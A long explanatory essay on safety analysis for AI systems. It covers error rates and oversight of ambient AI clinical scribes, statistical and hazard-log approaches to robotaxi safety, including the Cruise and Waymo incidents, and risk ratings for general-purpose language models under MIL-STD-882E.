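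*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot of a scribe at a Californian health system in 2024. Thirty-one doctors used it to create 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18% of the rated drafts, invented content in 11.5%, and real but misplaced or misattributed content in 9.3%. In 5.3% they found an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as a wrong dose in the plan. The doctors had volunteered for the pilot, and the software is now two years old. They could also report only the errors they noticed, so the true rates may have been higher.

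### How well doctors catch the errors

Neither study measured how many errors remained after the doctors signed, but Taylor and colleagues obtained editing figures from the vendor for 960 notes. Doctors left 14.9% of these unedited and changed a median of 9% of the words. The average for individual doctors ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The doctors had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, so many notes may have needed no changes, and leaving a note unedited was not necessarily careless. A doctor can also rewrite half a note for style and still miss an error in the dose.

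*For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and other health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, leaving about an eighth of them. This is the most encouraging figure, but it comes from an older technology whose errors are often garbled words. Those are easier to notice than a fluent sentence about an examination that never took place. The review adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. Fitzgerald (2026) warns in *AI Scribe Risk Awareness*, a lecture for emergency doctors, that polished notes feel more accurate than they are.

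Checking also takes time. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor who sees 15 patients in a morning would need more than an hour, which she may not have. *From authoring to editing*, a proposal for training junior doctors, argues that published evidence doesn't show whether reviewers are competent at the task or whether they do it at all.

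A rough calculation shows why this gap matters. If 5.3% of all 7,545 drafts in the Californian pilot contained a potentially serious error, that would be about 400 drafts. If doctors caught 90% of these errors, about 40 would reach the record, compared with about 200 if they caught half. The 90% figure matches the typical value HSE guidance allows for an operator's action, but assuming it for a tired doctor would require evidence.

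A practice could get such evidence by planting wrong doses and omissions in drafts of simulated consultations, then counting how many its doctors find. It should run the test at the end of a normal working session, when the doctors are as tired and hurried as they would be when checking real drafts. If it planted 30 errors and the doctors caught them all, it could conclude only that the miss rate is below about 10%, by the rule of three.

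The practice would also have to repeat the test. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that people may rely on an AI system more as it improves, until they are no longer really part of the decision, even though the design still assumes they are. A better scribe could therefore lead doctors to check its notes less carefully. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the share of unedited notes. A rise would be a reason to repeat the test, since it could mean either better drafts or less careful doctors.

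### From general practice to an emergency department

Suppose the same scribe moves to a hospital emergency department. The seven steps keep their names, so the old worksheet may look as if it still applies. Most of its rows no longer do, as this constructed comparison shows:

| Step | What changes | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Consent | The patient may be unconscious or confused, and more people may be in the room | Whole row |
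| 2. Recording | Several people speak at once, and care continues for hours with interruptions | Whole row |
| 3. AI draft | Staff give spoken orders, then change or cancel them | Whole row |
| 4. Check | The doctor has several patients, and a colleague may check the note after a shift change | Whole row |
| 5. Edit | The screen is the same, but colleagues may already have acted on the draft | Consequence and recovery |
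| 6. Signature | The person signing may have heard only part of the conversation | Whole row |
| 7. Transfer | The hospital uses different record software, and some patients arrive without a known identity | Whole row |

The plan changes too. In general practice, the doctor can finish the note before anyone relies on it. In an emergency, nurses may give drugs before the draft exists, and a later team may use the note to work out what the patient has already received. If the scribe records a planned drug as given, someone could withhold it.

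Fox and colleagues found a related error in one consultation. The clinician mentioned a thumb splint, then immediately chose a wrist brace instead. Two of the three scribes recorded that the patient had been given the thumb splint. One consultation isn't enough to tell how common this error is, but mid-sentence corrections are probably more frequent in a resuscitation room than in a booked appointment.

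Evidence from general practice doesn't transfer easily either. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) note in their editorial *AI Scribes* that researchers have mostly evaluated the products in primary care and outpatient clinics. In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, a simulation study of hospital work, junior doctors were surprised by how accurate the transcription was in noisy surroundings, but they still saw wrong doses and vague follow-up instructions. If their impressions are right, the emergency team should worry at least as much about the content of the scribe's notes as about how well it picks up speech over noise.

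A team could also find a new source of error in the first three steps. An emergency department may need interpreters at short notice, and Rabotin (2026) studied whether interpreters' mistakes carry over into AI-generated notes. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language can't catch such a mistake from her memory of the conversation, and a transcript of the interpreter's words would contain the same mistake.

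### What health authorities require

In its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, NHS England tells health organisations to appoint a Clinical Safety Officer and to produce a safety case, a hazard log and a monitoring plan. DCB0160, the clinical safety standard for organisations that deploy health software, requires all of these. The supplier must meet a companion standard, DCB0129, and the organisation should ask for the supplier's safety case report. The guidance lists wrong or incomplete notes and overreliance by users among the risks to deal with, but its template hazard logs were still in development.

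A practice could build its log from the SHERPA rows. For the ramipril error, the hazard is a wrong dose in the record, which another prescriber may follow. The causes are the wrong draft and the incomplete check, and the safeguard is confirming each dose separately. The assumption to watch is that the doctor has time to do this before signing. The practice would review the entry after a software update, a new template or a move to another clinic.

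NHS England also wants organisations to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. The vendor's figures on editing, like those in the Californian pilot, would therefore not be enough on their own. A practice would need to check some signed notes against the recordings, if it keeps the recordings long enough.

Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that organisations don't need explicit consent to use a scribe in a patient's own care, but must be open about using one. Under NHS England's guidance, they should also explain the recording beforehand and give people the chance to object. An emergency department would have to decide how to apply this to a patient who arrives unconscious.

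The doctor's check also affects whether a scribe counts as a medical device. Under the MHRA's guidance of July 2026, a product that only transcribes or summarises a conversation for a clinician to review is not a medical device, but one that files notes without review, decides which tests the patient needs and orders them is. The MHRA goes by the manufacturer's intended purpose, as shown in its instructions and marketing, so a scribe whose notes doctors habitually sign unread has the same status as one whose notes they read carefully.

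Some doctors object to this reliance on review. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports criticism that the ruling leaves doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* says that suppliers previously had to register their products as low-risk medical devices to join the NHS list of scribe suppliers. Products outside the device rules still need a clinical safety case, but the hospital or practice now does more of the work of finding out how its doctors use the scribe.

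NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospital leaders on the same day, confirms that users remain responsible for checking the output. It also asks boards to consider automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and to secure contractual rights to deal with changes such as updates to the AI model. HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026) reported in August that HSSIB had begun to investigate the safety of scribes in hospitals. HSSIB expects to publish in summer 2027, so hospitals that adopt scribes before then will have to write their hazard logs without its findings.

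### Work as people do it

A common objection to task analysis is that it describes work as managers imagine it. Human Reliability gives an example from an intensive care unit, where experienced nurses sometimes gave urgent, relatively safe drugs before a doctor had prescribed them. Hospital rules forbade this, but waiting could be more dangerous. The analysts suggested letting nurses record such a dose and alerting a doctor at once to review it. The nurses replied that managers would ban the practice if they learned of it. An analyst who relied on the written rules would have missed the practice and the reason for it.

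Human Reliability's answer is to observe the real work before listing the steps. This helps, but a list of steps still describes one normal way of working, and departures from it count as errors. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, is based on the idea that people constantly adjust their work to the conditions, and that these adjustments usually make things go right. HSSIB's *News, events and blog* includes FRAM in a series on the methods its investigators use.

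In FRAM, the analyst describes the work as functions instead of a sequence of steps. A function is anything that people or machines do to produce a result, and it can have up to six aspects. For the doctor's check, they might be:

| Aspect | Meaning | Example for the doctor's check |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function or what it works on | The finished draft |
| Output | What it produces | A note ready to sign |
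| Precondition | What must be true beforehand | The transcript is available |
| Resource | What it uses | The doctor's time and attention |
| Control | What guides it | The practice's rule on what to check |
| Time | When it has to happen | Before the next patient comes in |

The analyst then connects the functions. The output of "draft the note" is the input of "check the draft", and a late arrival in the waiting room affects the time available. The analyst asks how each function's output normally varies and how these variations could combine. Hollnagel uses the term "resonance" for several ordinary variations reinforcing one another until the result is far from normal.

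In an invented example, a clinic runs 20 minutes late, so the doctor leaves her notes until lunch. This usually does no harm, and her patients wait less. A recent update has made the scribe's drafts longer, which some colleagues like. At lunch she takes two phone calls while checking nine notes from memory, and she misses the ramipril dose. Each of these variations is common, and none would look like a cause of harm by itself.

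A team using SHERPA would also identify the incomplete check, but might respond by telling doctors to be more thorough. The FRAM analysis suggests other remedies, such as shorter drafts or two free minutes after each appointment. It also suggests what to monitor, including how long after a consultation the doctor signs the note and how many notes a doctor signs in one sitting.

FRAM doesn't need failure rates, but it needs honest accounts of ordinary days, which can be hard to get, as the example of the intensive care nurses shows. It also doesn't rank its findings, and with enough functions on the diagram an analyst can find a harmful combination almost anywhere. The practice could test one such combination with the planted errors described earlier, by having doctors check half the simulated notes straight after the consultation and half after lunch. If they missed no more errors after lunch,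 the delay would be a poor explanation for missed errors and the practice should look for another.

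## Robotaxis: scenarios, triggering conditions and road miles

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road and failed to stop. On faster roads, the software could detect standing water and slow down without stopping, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. The same day, Waymo tightened its limits on driving in bad weather, and it soon recalled 3,791 vehicles.

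That account involves no broken part. Slowing down for water is sensible on most wet roads and dangerous only where the water is too deep to cross.

### Harm without a malfunction

Car makers have a separate standard for such cases, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers cars that work as designed and still cause harm, whereas ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning electronics. ISO 21448 defines the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". These can be in the specification, for example if nobody stated what the car should do when it reaches deep water, or in performance, for example if the sensors cannot judge how deep the water is.

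The 2022 edition is the first full edition and is still current. The identical British text, BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), has the status "Current, Under Review", so a revision may follow.

An insufficiency can stay harmless for years until the car meets a triggering condition. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes triggering conditions as specific conditions of a driving scenario that set off a reaction by the system, which may lead to a hazardous event. For the flooded road, the triggering condition is deep water on a fast road, and the hazardous behaviour is driving on into it. To find triggering conditions, a team can start with a known weakness, such as a camera that struggles with low sun, and look for places where the sun would be low. Or it can go through the operating domain, the conditions under which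 the car is meant to work, and ask how the car would respond to each. Both searches require a specification and people who know the roads, but no failure data.

The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A dark traffic light at a quiet crossroads, which the car treats as a four-way stop | A flooded fast road, after engineers have identified the problem |
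| **Unknown** | A strange vehicle that nobody has listed, which the car passes safely | A flooded fast road, before anyone has considered it |

Engineers try to shrink both the known and the unknown hazardous areas. When they know of a hazardous scenario, they can change the software or narrow the operating domain, then test the result. Waymo, for example, found that its cars could enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, reports that the company restricted freeway driving while it developed a fix. To find unknown hazardous scenarios, engineers rely on long test drives, varied simulations and reports from the field. They cannot count the unknown scenarios that remain, so they must estimate the number indirectly.

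Two other documents cover matters that ISO 21448 treats in less detail. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI components in road vehicles. If a team using ISO 21448 concludes that its pedestrian detector has to work in low sun, ISO/PAS 8800 offers guidance on turning that conclusion into requirements for the training data, the model and its tests, and on monitoring the model after release. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case for the whole autonomous product, including its maintenance and the people who assist it remotely. It includes long lists of things a team might forget to consider. It sets no required mileage or crash rate, so a developer must still argue that its evidence is sufficient.

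### Where 275 million miles comes from

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. It applies the reasoning behind the rule of three to deaths per mile.

If miles are independent, a developer who wants to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than F deaths per mile needs to drive n miles without a death, where

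n ≈ 3.0 / F

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* quotes the report's figure that American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Putting F = 0.0000000109 into the formula gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that they would need more than 12 years to drive the full distance.

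A modest improvement over human drivers takes much longer to demonstrate than a large one. Under Kalra and Paddock's model, demonstrating a 20% lower death rate takes about 5 billion miles of driving. Around 43 people would die over that distance at the lower rate, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

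Ten years later, Waymo has driven almost the 275 million miles in their best-known result. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. But the 275 million miles had to be free of deaths, and an article in a Tucson newspaper, *Data*, describes a fatal crash in September 2025. A motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind, fell and was struck by another car, whose driver fled. Waymo may not be to blame, but the average for human drivers also includes deaths that the driver did not cause.

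With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. One death in 271.3 million miles gives a 95% upper bound on the death rate of about 1.75 per 100 million miles, which is 60% above the human average. The newspaper looked at only twelve months of crash reports, and a second death would raise the required distance to about 578 million miles. The true death rate of Waymo's cars could be far below the human average, but they have not yet driven enough miles to show it.

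### What the crash record establishes

Less severe crashes are much more common, so a fleet needs fewer miles to show a difference. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas, on surface streets:

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
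| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

At these rates, robotaxis had about 180 crashes with any reported injury, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. The reduction was 96% for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% for rear-end injury crashes.

Waymo has an interest in these results, but it publishes the underlying data. Its method comes from peer-reviewed work, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. The human benchmark still involves judgement. For example, Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It adjusts the benchmark for location but not for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

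An independent study of older data reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an institute funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It excluded duplicates and minor scrapes, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco the difference was only 35%, whereas Waymo now reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes there. The two figures cover different crashes and periods, so they don't contradict each other, but neither is a general measure of how much safer the cars are.

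IIHS also found a crash rate 4% above the human rate in Austin, where it had little data. Data are also limited in Atlanta, Waymo's newest listed city. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes there in 8.6 million miles, which its site shows as a 100% reduction. At the human rate, about 1.9 such crashes would be expected over that distance. Even if Waymo's cars had the same rate, there would be about a 15% chance of seeing none.

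A new software release also starts without a road record of its own. Waymo combines miles driven with many releases because separating them would leave too few crashes for comparison. In autumn 2025 its cars covered about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, so a release in use for seven weeks would cover about 14 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper bound for that release would be about 21 deaths per 100 million miles, some 20 times the human average. Waymo says it instead decides whether each release is ready through a safety framework that covers the vehicle's design, driving behaviour and operations.

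The comparisons also do not cover snow, since none of the cities gets much of it, and they cover only one company. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, and 10 involving Zoox, but it could not calculate crash rates because neither company had published its mileage.

### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out everything the developer knew before road testing. Conservative Bayesian inference adds that knowledge, and it requires only a partial statement rather than a complete prior, such as "we are 90% confident that this car is at least a hundred times safer than an average driver". Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence after the test.

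Let p be the human death rate, ε the much lower rate that the engineers aimed for, and θ their confidence that they achieved it. If the fleet drives n miles without a death, the least favourable prior has only two possibilities. The car's rate is exactly ε, with probability θ, or just above p, with probability 1 − θ. The odds that the car is at least as safe as human drivers are then

θ / (1 − θ) × e^((p − ε) × n)

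A confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. With θ at 90%, the odds start at 9 to 1, so the miles need to multiply them by 19/9, or about 2.1. With ε at a hundredth of p, this takes about 69 million miles, which agrees with the result in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The same formula shows how much depends on the starting confidence:

| Confidence before driving that the car is 100 times safer | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers |
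|---|---|
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row is a warning, because a developer who could persuade a regulator of 95% confidence at the start would not have to drive at all. A researcher who has reanalysed Kalra and Paddock's problem writes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

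That confidence has to come from hazard analysis, simulation and testing. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but 18% of the crashes in the second group still happened in the simulation, so the study does not by itself support a claim of "a hundred times safer".

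A death also weakens a strong prior more than a weak one. A car a hundred times safer than human drivers would be a hundred times less likely to have a fatal crash on any given mile, so one death cuts the odds in the example from 9 to 1 to about 1 to 11. The fleet would then need at least 496 million miles in total, more than the 435 million required without a prior. For a record with 43 deaths, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* finds that the conservative method needs 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods it compares.

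The formula also treats each mile as an independent trial, which is doubtful when many cars repeat the same routes. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests whose results may depend on one another. The extension requires another prior belief, about how strong that dependence might be.

When a company enters a new city, the miles it has driven elsewhere count only as far as they support the prior for that city. If the engineers were 90% confident in Phoenix but can justify only 50% for a city with trams and snow, they need about 273 million new miles instead of 69 million. They could justify higher confidence by showing which conditions the two cities share and testing the others separately.

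### Scenario types that appear only once

Another calculation uses a log of scenarios to estimate how often a car will meet something new. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published the idea, which he credited to Alan Turing. If a log contains n trips and N₁ scenario types that appear exactly once, the probability that the next trip will be of an unseen type is about

N₁ / n

Suppose a team assigns each of 4,000 trips to one type, based on the most unusual thing the car encountered. If twelve types appear exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next trip will be of a type not yet seen is 12/4,000, or 0.3%.

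This works because the next trip should behave much like a trip removed from the log. A removed trip's type will be missing from the other 3,999 only if it was one of the 12 trips that are alone in their type. Removing each trip in turn would therefore produce an unseen type 12 times in 4,000.

At 100,000 trips a week, 0.3% means about 300 trips of an unseen type in the first week. Most might be harmless, since the estimate combines the two "unknown" areas in ISO 21448, hazardous and safe. The estimate also depends on how finely the team sorts its trips. If the team divides "stopped school bus" by side of the road and number of lanes, more types will appear only once and the estimate will rise. The team therefore has to keep the categories fixed to track the estimate over time. Twelve is also a small count, so the true probability could easily be half the estimate or nearly twice it.

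In a new city, the 0.3% estimate no longer applies, because the next trip comes from a different mix. If six types that were absent from the old log each appear once in the first 200 trips there, the new estimate is 6/200, or 3%, ten times as high. The team can get this estimate within days, much sooner than an estimate of the death rate, and can then analyse those six trips.

### A person beneath the car

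On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars that month, and in November the company recalled the software in 950 vehicles.

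Exponent, an engineering consultancy that investigated the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The car therefore pulled over to clear the road, as it was designed to do after such an impact. In ISO 21448's terms, misjudging the collision was a performance insufficiency. There was arguably a specification insufficiency too, because the car could move after hitting something without establishing that nobody was underneath.

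A hazard log entry written before the crash could have looked like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car moves while a person is beneath it or caught against it |
| Possible losses | Death or crushing injuries |
| Triggering conditions | A collision pushes someone under the car; someone falls beside it while it is stopped |
| Insufficiencies | The sensors see little beneath the car; the software misjudges where the impact occurred |
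| Safeguard | After any contact, the car stays still until the sensors or a remote employee confirm that nobody is underneath |
| Test | A second vehicle knocks a dummy into the car's path from several angles |
| Conflict to settle | A stationary car may block traffic or a fire engine |
| Assumption to watch | The software recognises every contact with a person |
| Owner | Head of collision response |

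The entry leaves out the driver who hit the pedestrian first, so a team could write it without imagining that sequence. They could treat "pull over" as a control action and ask when it would be unsafe. An FMEA team could reach the same entry by considering a collision sensor that reports an impact on the wrong side. Either team would need to examine the car's behaviour after a crash as carefully as its attempts to avoid one.

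Road testing was unlikely to reveal the problem in time. Cruise estimated in its recall report that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at one collision per 10 million miles, a test of that length would have had more than a one-in-three chance of missing the problem. If someone had thought of it, a test with a dummy could have revealed the problem in an afternoon.

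### The trouble with hindsight

Anyone who writes that entry today knows how the crash happened. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had supposedly ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than the other readers did, even when he asked them to judge as if they had not known it. Engineers reading about the Cruise crash are susceptible to the same hindsight bias.

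A fairer back-test would give analysts only the design documents and operating domain from before the crash, and a fixed amount of time. None of them should know about the incident, which rules out most robotaxi engineers in this case, so less famous incidents make better tests. The judges should also decide in advance what counts as a hit. An entry should count only if it is specific enough to produce a test that the old software would have failed. "Collision with a pedestrian" should not count, because it would not have led anyone to change the pull-over manoeuvre.

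A team that listed 5,000 hazards might include the right one but never test it, so the judges could require that hazard to be among the first 50 the team would have acted on. Even then, success with one crash shows only that a method can find such a hazard, not how often it does.

The conflict in the entry also helps explain the designers' choice. Robotaxis that stopped in traffic had already drawn complaints in San Francisco, so the designers had a good reason to make cars clear the road after a minor collision. Requiring every car to stay where it was would have reduced the hazard of moving after a collision but increased the hazard of blocking traffic.

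### School buses and a new software release

Two years later, Waymo had a similar conflict. Its cars had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights are turned off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, describes cars that stopped correctly, classified themselves as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and then drove past the bus while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

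The feature was already present, but the behaviour appeared only with a software release of August 20, 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. An analysis of the older software might have listed both functions and found no problem. A context shift usually comes from outside the software, such as a move to a new city, but here a change to one part of the software altered the inputs to another. A team could have caught this by reopening every entry that relied on predictions and repeating the tests with stopped buses.

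Waymo traced the first known case to September 22, found the cause in October and updated all affected cars between November 5 and 17. It recalled 3,067 vehicles in December, after 12 traffic citations. There had been no collisions, so these events would not have appeared in the injury rates that Waymo publishes.

NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, because most of the violations under review happened after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

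At least one of the later violations had a different cause. In Austin on January 12, 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote employee about whether the bus had active signals. The employee answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) cites the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings for this account. A hazard log entry should therefore describe the hazard as "the car passes a bus that is loading or unloading children" and list the prediction error as only one of its causes. Otherwise the team may close the entry after fixing the software, even though a remote employee's error can still cause the same hazard.

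### Indicators for the assumptions

UL 4600 requires developers to monitor safety performance indicators. Each indicator combines a measurement with a threshold and is tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is no longer valid as written, and the team has to reopen that part of the analysis even if nobody has been hurt. According to ISO, ISO 21448 also has a clause on the operation phase, which covers topics for observation and a process for resolving problems.

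For the hazards in this section, a team might choose indicators like these:

| Assumption in the analysis | Indicator | Reopen the analysis when |
|---|---|---|
| The car stays stopped for a school bus with active signals | Wrongful passes per 1,000 encounters | Anyone confirms a single pass |
| Remote employees describe the scene correctly | Share of wrong answers in a weekly sample checked against video | More than 1 in 1,000 is wrong |
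| The car stays still after contact with a person | Movements after contact without confirmation that nobody is underneath | One occurs |
| The scenario list is nearly complete for this city | Good-Turing estimate from local trips | It reaches twice its value at release |

The thresholds are invented, and a real team would have to justify them. The school-bus indicator uses encounters instead of miles because a car that drives at night may cover thousands of miles without encountering a school bus. By the rule of three, about 3,000 encounters without a wrongful pass would support a rate below 1 in 1,000, which is much easier to reach than 275 million miles without a death. The sample of remote answers must be about as large, since a hundred correct answers would be too few to support an error rate of 1 in 1,000.

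An indicator can fail for the same reason as the car. If the software doesn't detect that the car has hit a person, it won't record any later movement as movement after contact, and the indicator will stay at zero. Similarly, a car that misreads a school bus's signals may log an illegal pass as lawful. The team therefore needs evidence from outside the driving software, such as separate reviews of camera footage, citations and complaints. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, and its count did not depend on how the software had interpreted the buses' signals.

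## General-purpose models: conditions of use and risk ratings without failure rates

A general-purpose language model often has no operating domain like the one that limits a robotaxi to certain streets, speeds and weather. One model may write birthday poems, summarise medical notes and handle a firm's payments. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risk of such a model in general, because every use brings its own hazards and there are too many uses to examine. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design under specific airworthiness requirements and have no certificate for all kinds of vehicle.

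She would keep FMEA, which examines parts, for hardware and make it one piece of a broader assessment of how the whole system behaves under stated conditions of use.

### From conditions of use to hazards

Khlaaf describes an AI system's operating domain under five headings. The last column below is an invented example, an assistant that handles a firm's invoices:

| Category | What the team writes down | Invoice assistant |
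|---|---|---|
| Application | The field in which people use the system | Finance |
| Users and agents | People who use it, check it or are affected by it | A clerk who approves payments; suppliers |
| Vector | Where a problem can enter or spread | Invoices that arrive by email |
| Protected characteristics | Traits that may expose some people to more harm | Language, national origin |
| Assets | What the firm could lose | Money, suppliers' bank details |

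The team then asks what could go wrong where the categories overlap. For emailed invoices and money, one hazard is a forged invoice with a criminal's account number. For suppliers and language, the assistant might confuse two foreign firms whose names look alike in the Latin alphabet and pay the wrong one.

Analysts should also examine the clerk's role. Khlaaf lists several possible roles for a person in the loop, including catching errors, taking responsibility and being a mere "warm body". A clerk who approves 200 payments an hour may have become a warm body, even if the firm's documents describe her as a safeguard.

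Khlaaf's sample lists contain 17 applications, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset, which make 2,261 combinations before the team considers users or vectors. Choosing finance as the application reduces them to 133. Many combinations will reveal no hazards, but Khlaaf wants teams to consider every category, even those that don't look risky. Teams can use the categories, like guide words, without failure data, but somebody has to decide what the system is for.

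The firm that deploys the assistant can make that decision and enforce part of it, for instance by giving the assistant no access to customer records. The model's developer has a harder task, because its customers use the model for thousands of purposes and some will misuse it. Leaving chemical weapons out of the stated domain doesn't stop anyone from asking about them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that risk management should cover unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, but that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Khlaaf's categories therefore suit a deploying firm better than a developer, who also has to analyse uses that nobody approved.

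### A likelihood without a denominator

Khlaaf gives a sample rating for a language model that writes biased text that harms or benefits some groups more than others. She rates the severity "critical", the second highest of four levels, and the likelihood "occasional", which she defines as a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, or as something that "will occur several times".

The example doesn't specify what the probability refers to. If it applies to each response, a service that writes a million responses a day would produce between 1,000 and 100,000 biased ones, far more than "several". If it is the chance that the model ever writes biased text, the model would have at least a 90% chance of never doing so, which is hard to believe. The severity is also uncertain, since a biased birthday poem does less damage than biased advice to a court. Khlaaf offers the rating only as an illustration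 and leaves estimating likelihood outside the scope of her paper. The example still supports her main argument, because neither the probability nor the severity means much without a stated use.

A team could measure the likelihood for a stated use. Suppose an employer wants the model to screen job applications. The team submits 2,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and the model's recommendation differs in 30 pairs, or 1.5%. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the model chooses words partly at random. The team therefore also submits 2,000 pairs of identical applications, and the recommendation differs in 10 pairs, or 0.5%. Subtracting this from the first rate suggests that the names change the recommendation in roughly 1% of pairs. This rate falls within Khlaaf's band, but it applies only to this employer's jobs, these names and these instructions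 to the model.

### Rating software by how much it controls

Khlaaf recommends building on MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's 2012 standard for system safety. For most hazards, the standard combines severity with probability. For software it uses a different rating, on the grounds that the failure probability of a software function is hard to determine and that historical data can't supply it. The team instead combines severity with the degree of control the software has. A grid gives the resulting criticality index, from 1 for the most demanding to 5 for software with no effect on safety:

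| Control category | Meaning | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | The software acts, and nothing can reliably step in to prevent an accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | The software acts, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Somebody or something else must complete the command, and independent safeguards cover each hazardous condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
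| 4. Influential | The software informs decisions, but avoiding an accident doesn't depend on the operator acting on it | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | The software has no part in any hazard | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines how much analysis and testing the developers must do. At index 4 they test the software specifically for safety. At index 3 they do this testing in depth and also analyse the requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds analysis of the detailed design, and index 1 adds analysis of the code.

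Suppose a wrong payment by the invoice assistant could cost the firm $2 million. The standard classes a loss of between $1 million and $10 million as critical. In the first version, the assistant only drafts payments. The clerk compares each account number with a register of suppliers, and the bank separately checks the payee's name. These checks put the assistant in category 3, which gives an index of 3 for a critical loss.

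The firm then drops both checks and lets the same assistant send payments itself, instantly and irreversibly. The assistant moves to category 1 and its index becomes 1. The model and the invoices haven't changed, and the assistant makes as many mistakes as before. But a mistake now costs money immediately, so the firm has to analyse the design and the code as well. If the bank instead held each payment for a day while a separate program checked it, the assistant would be in category 2, with an index of 2.

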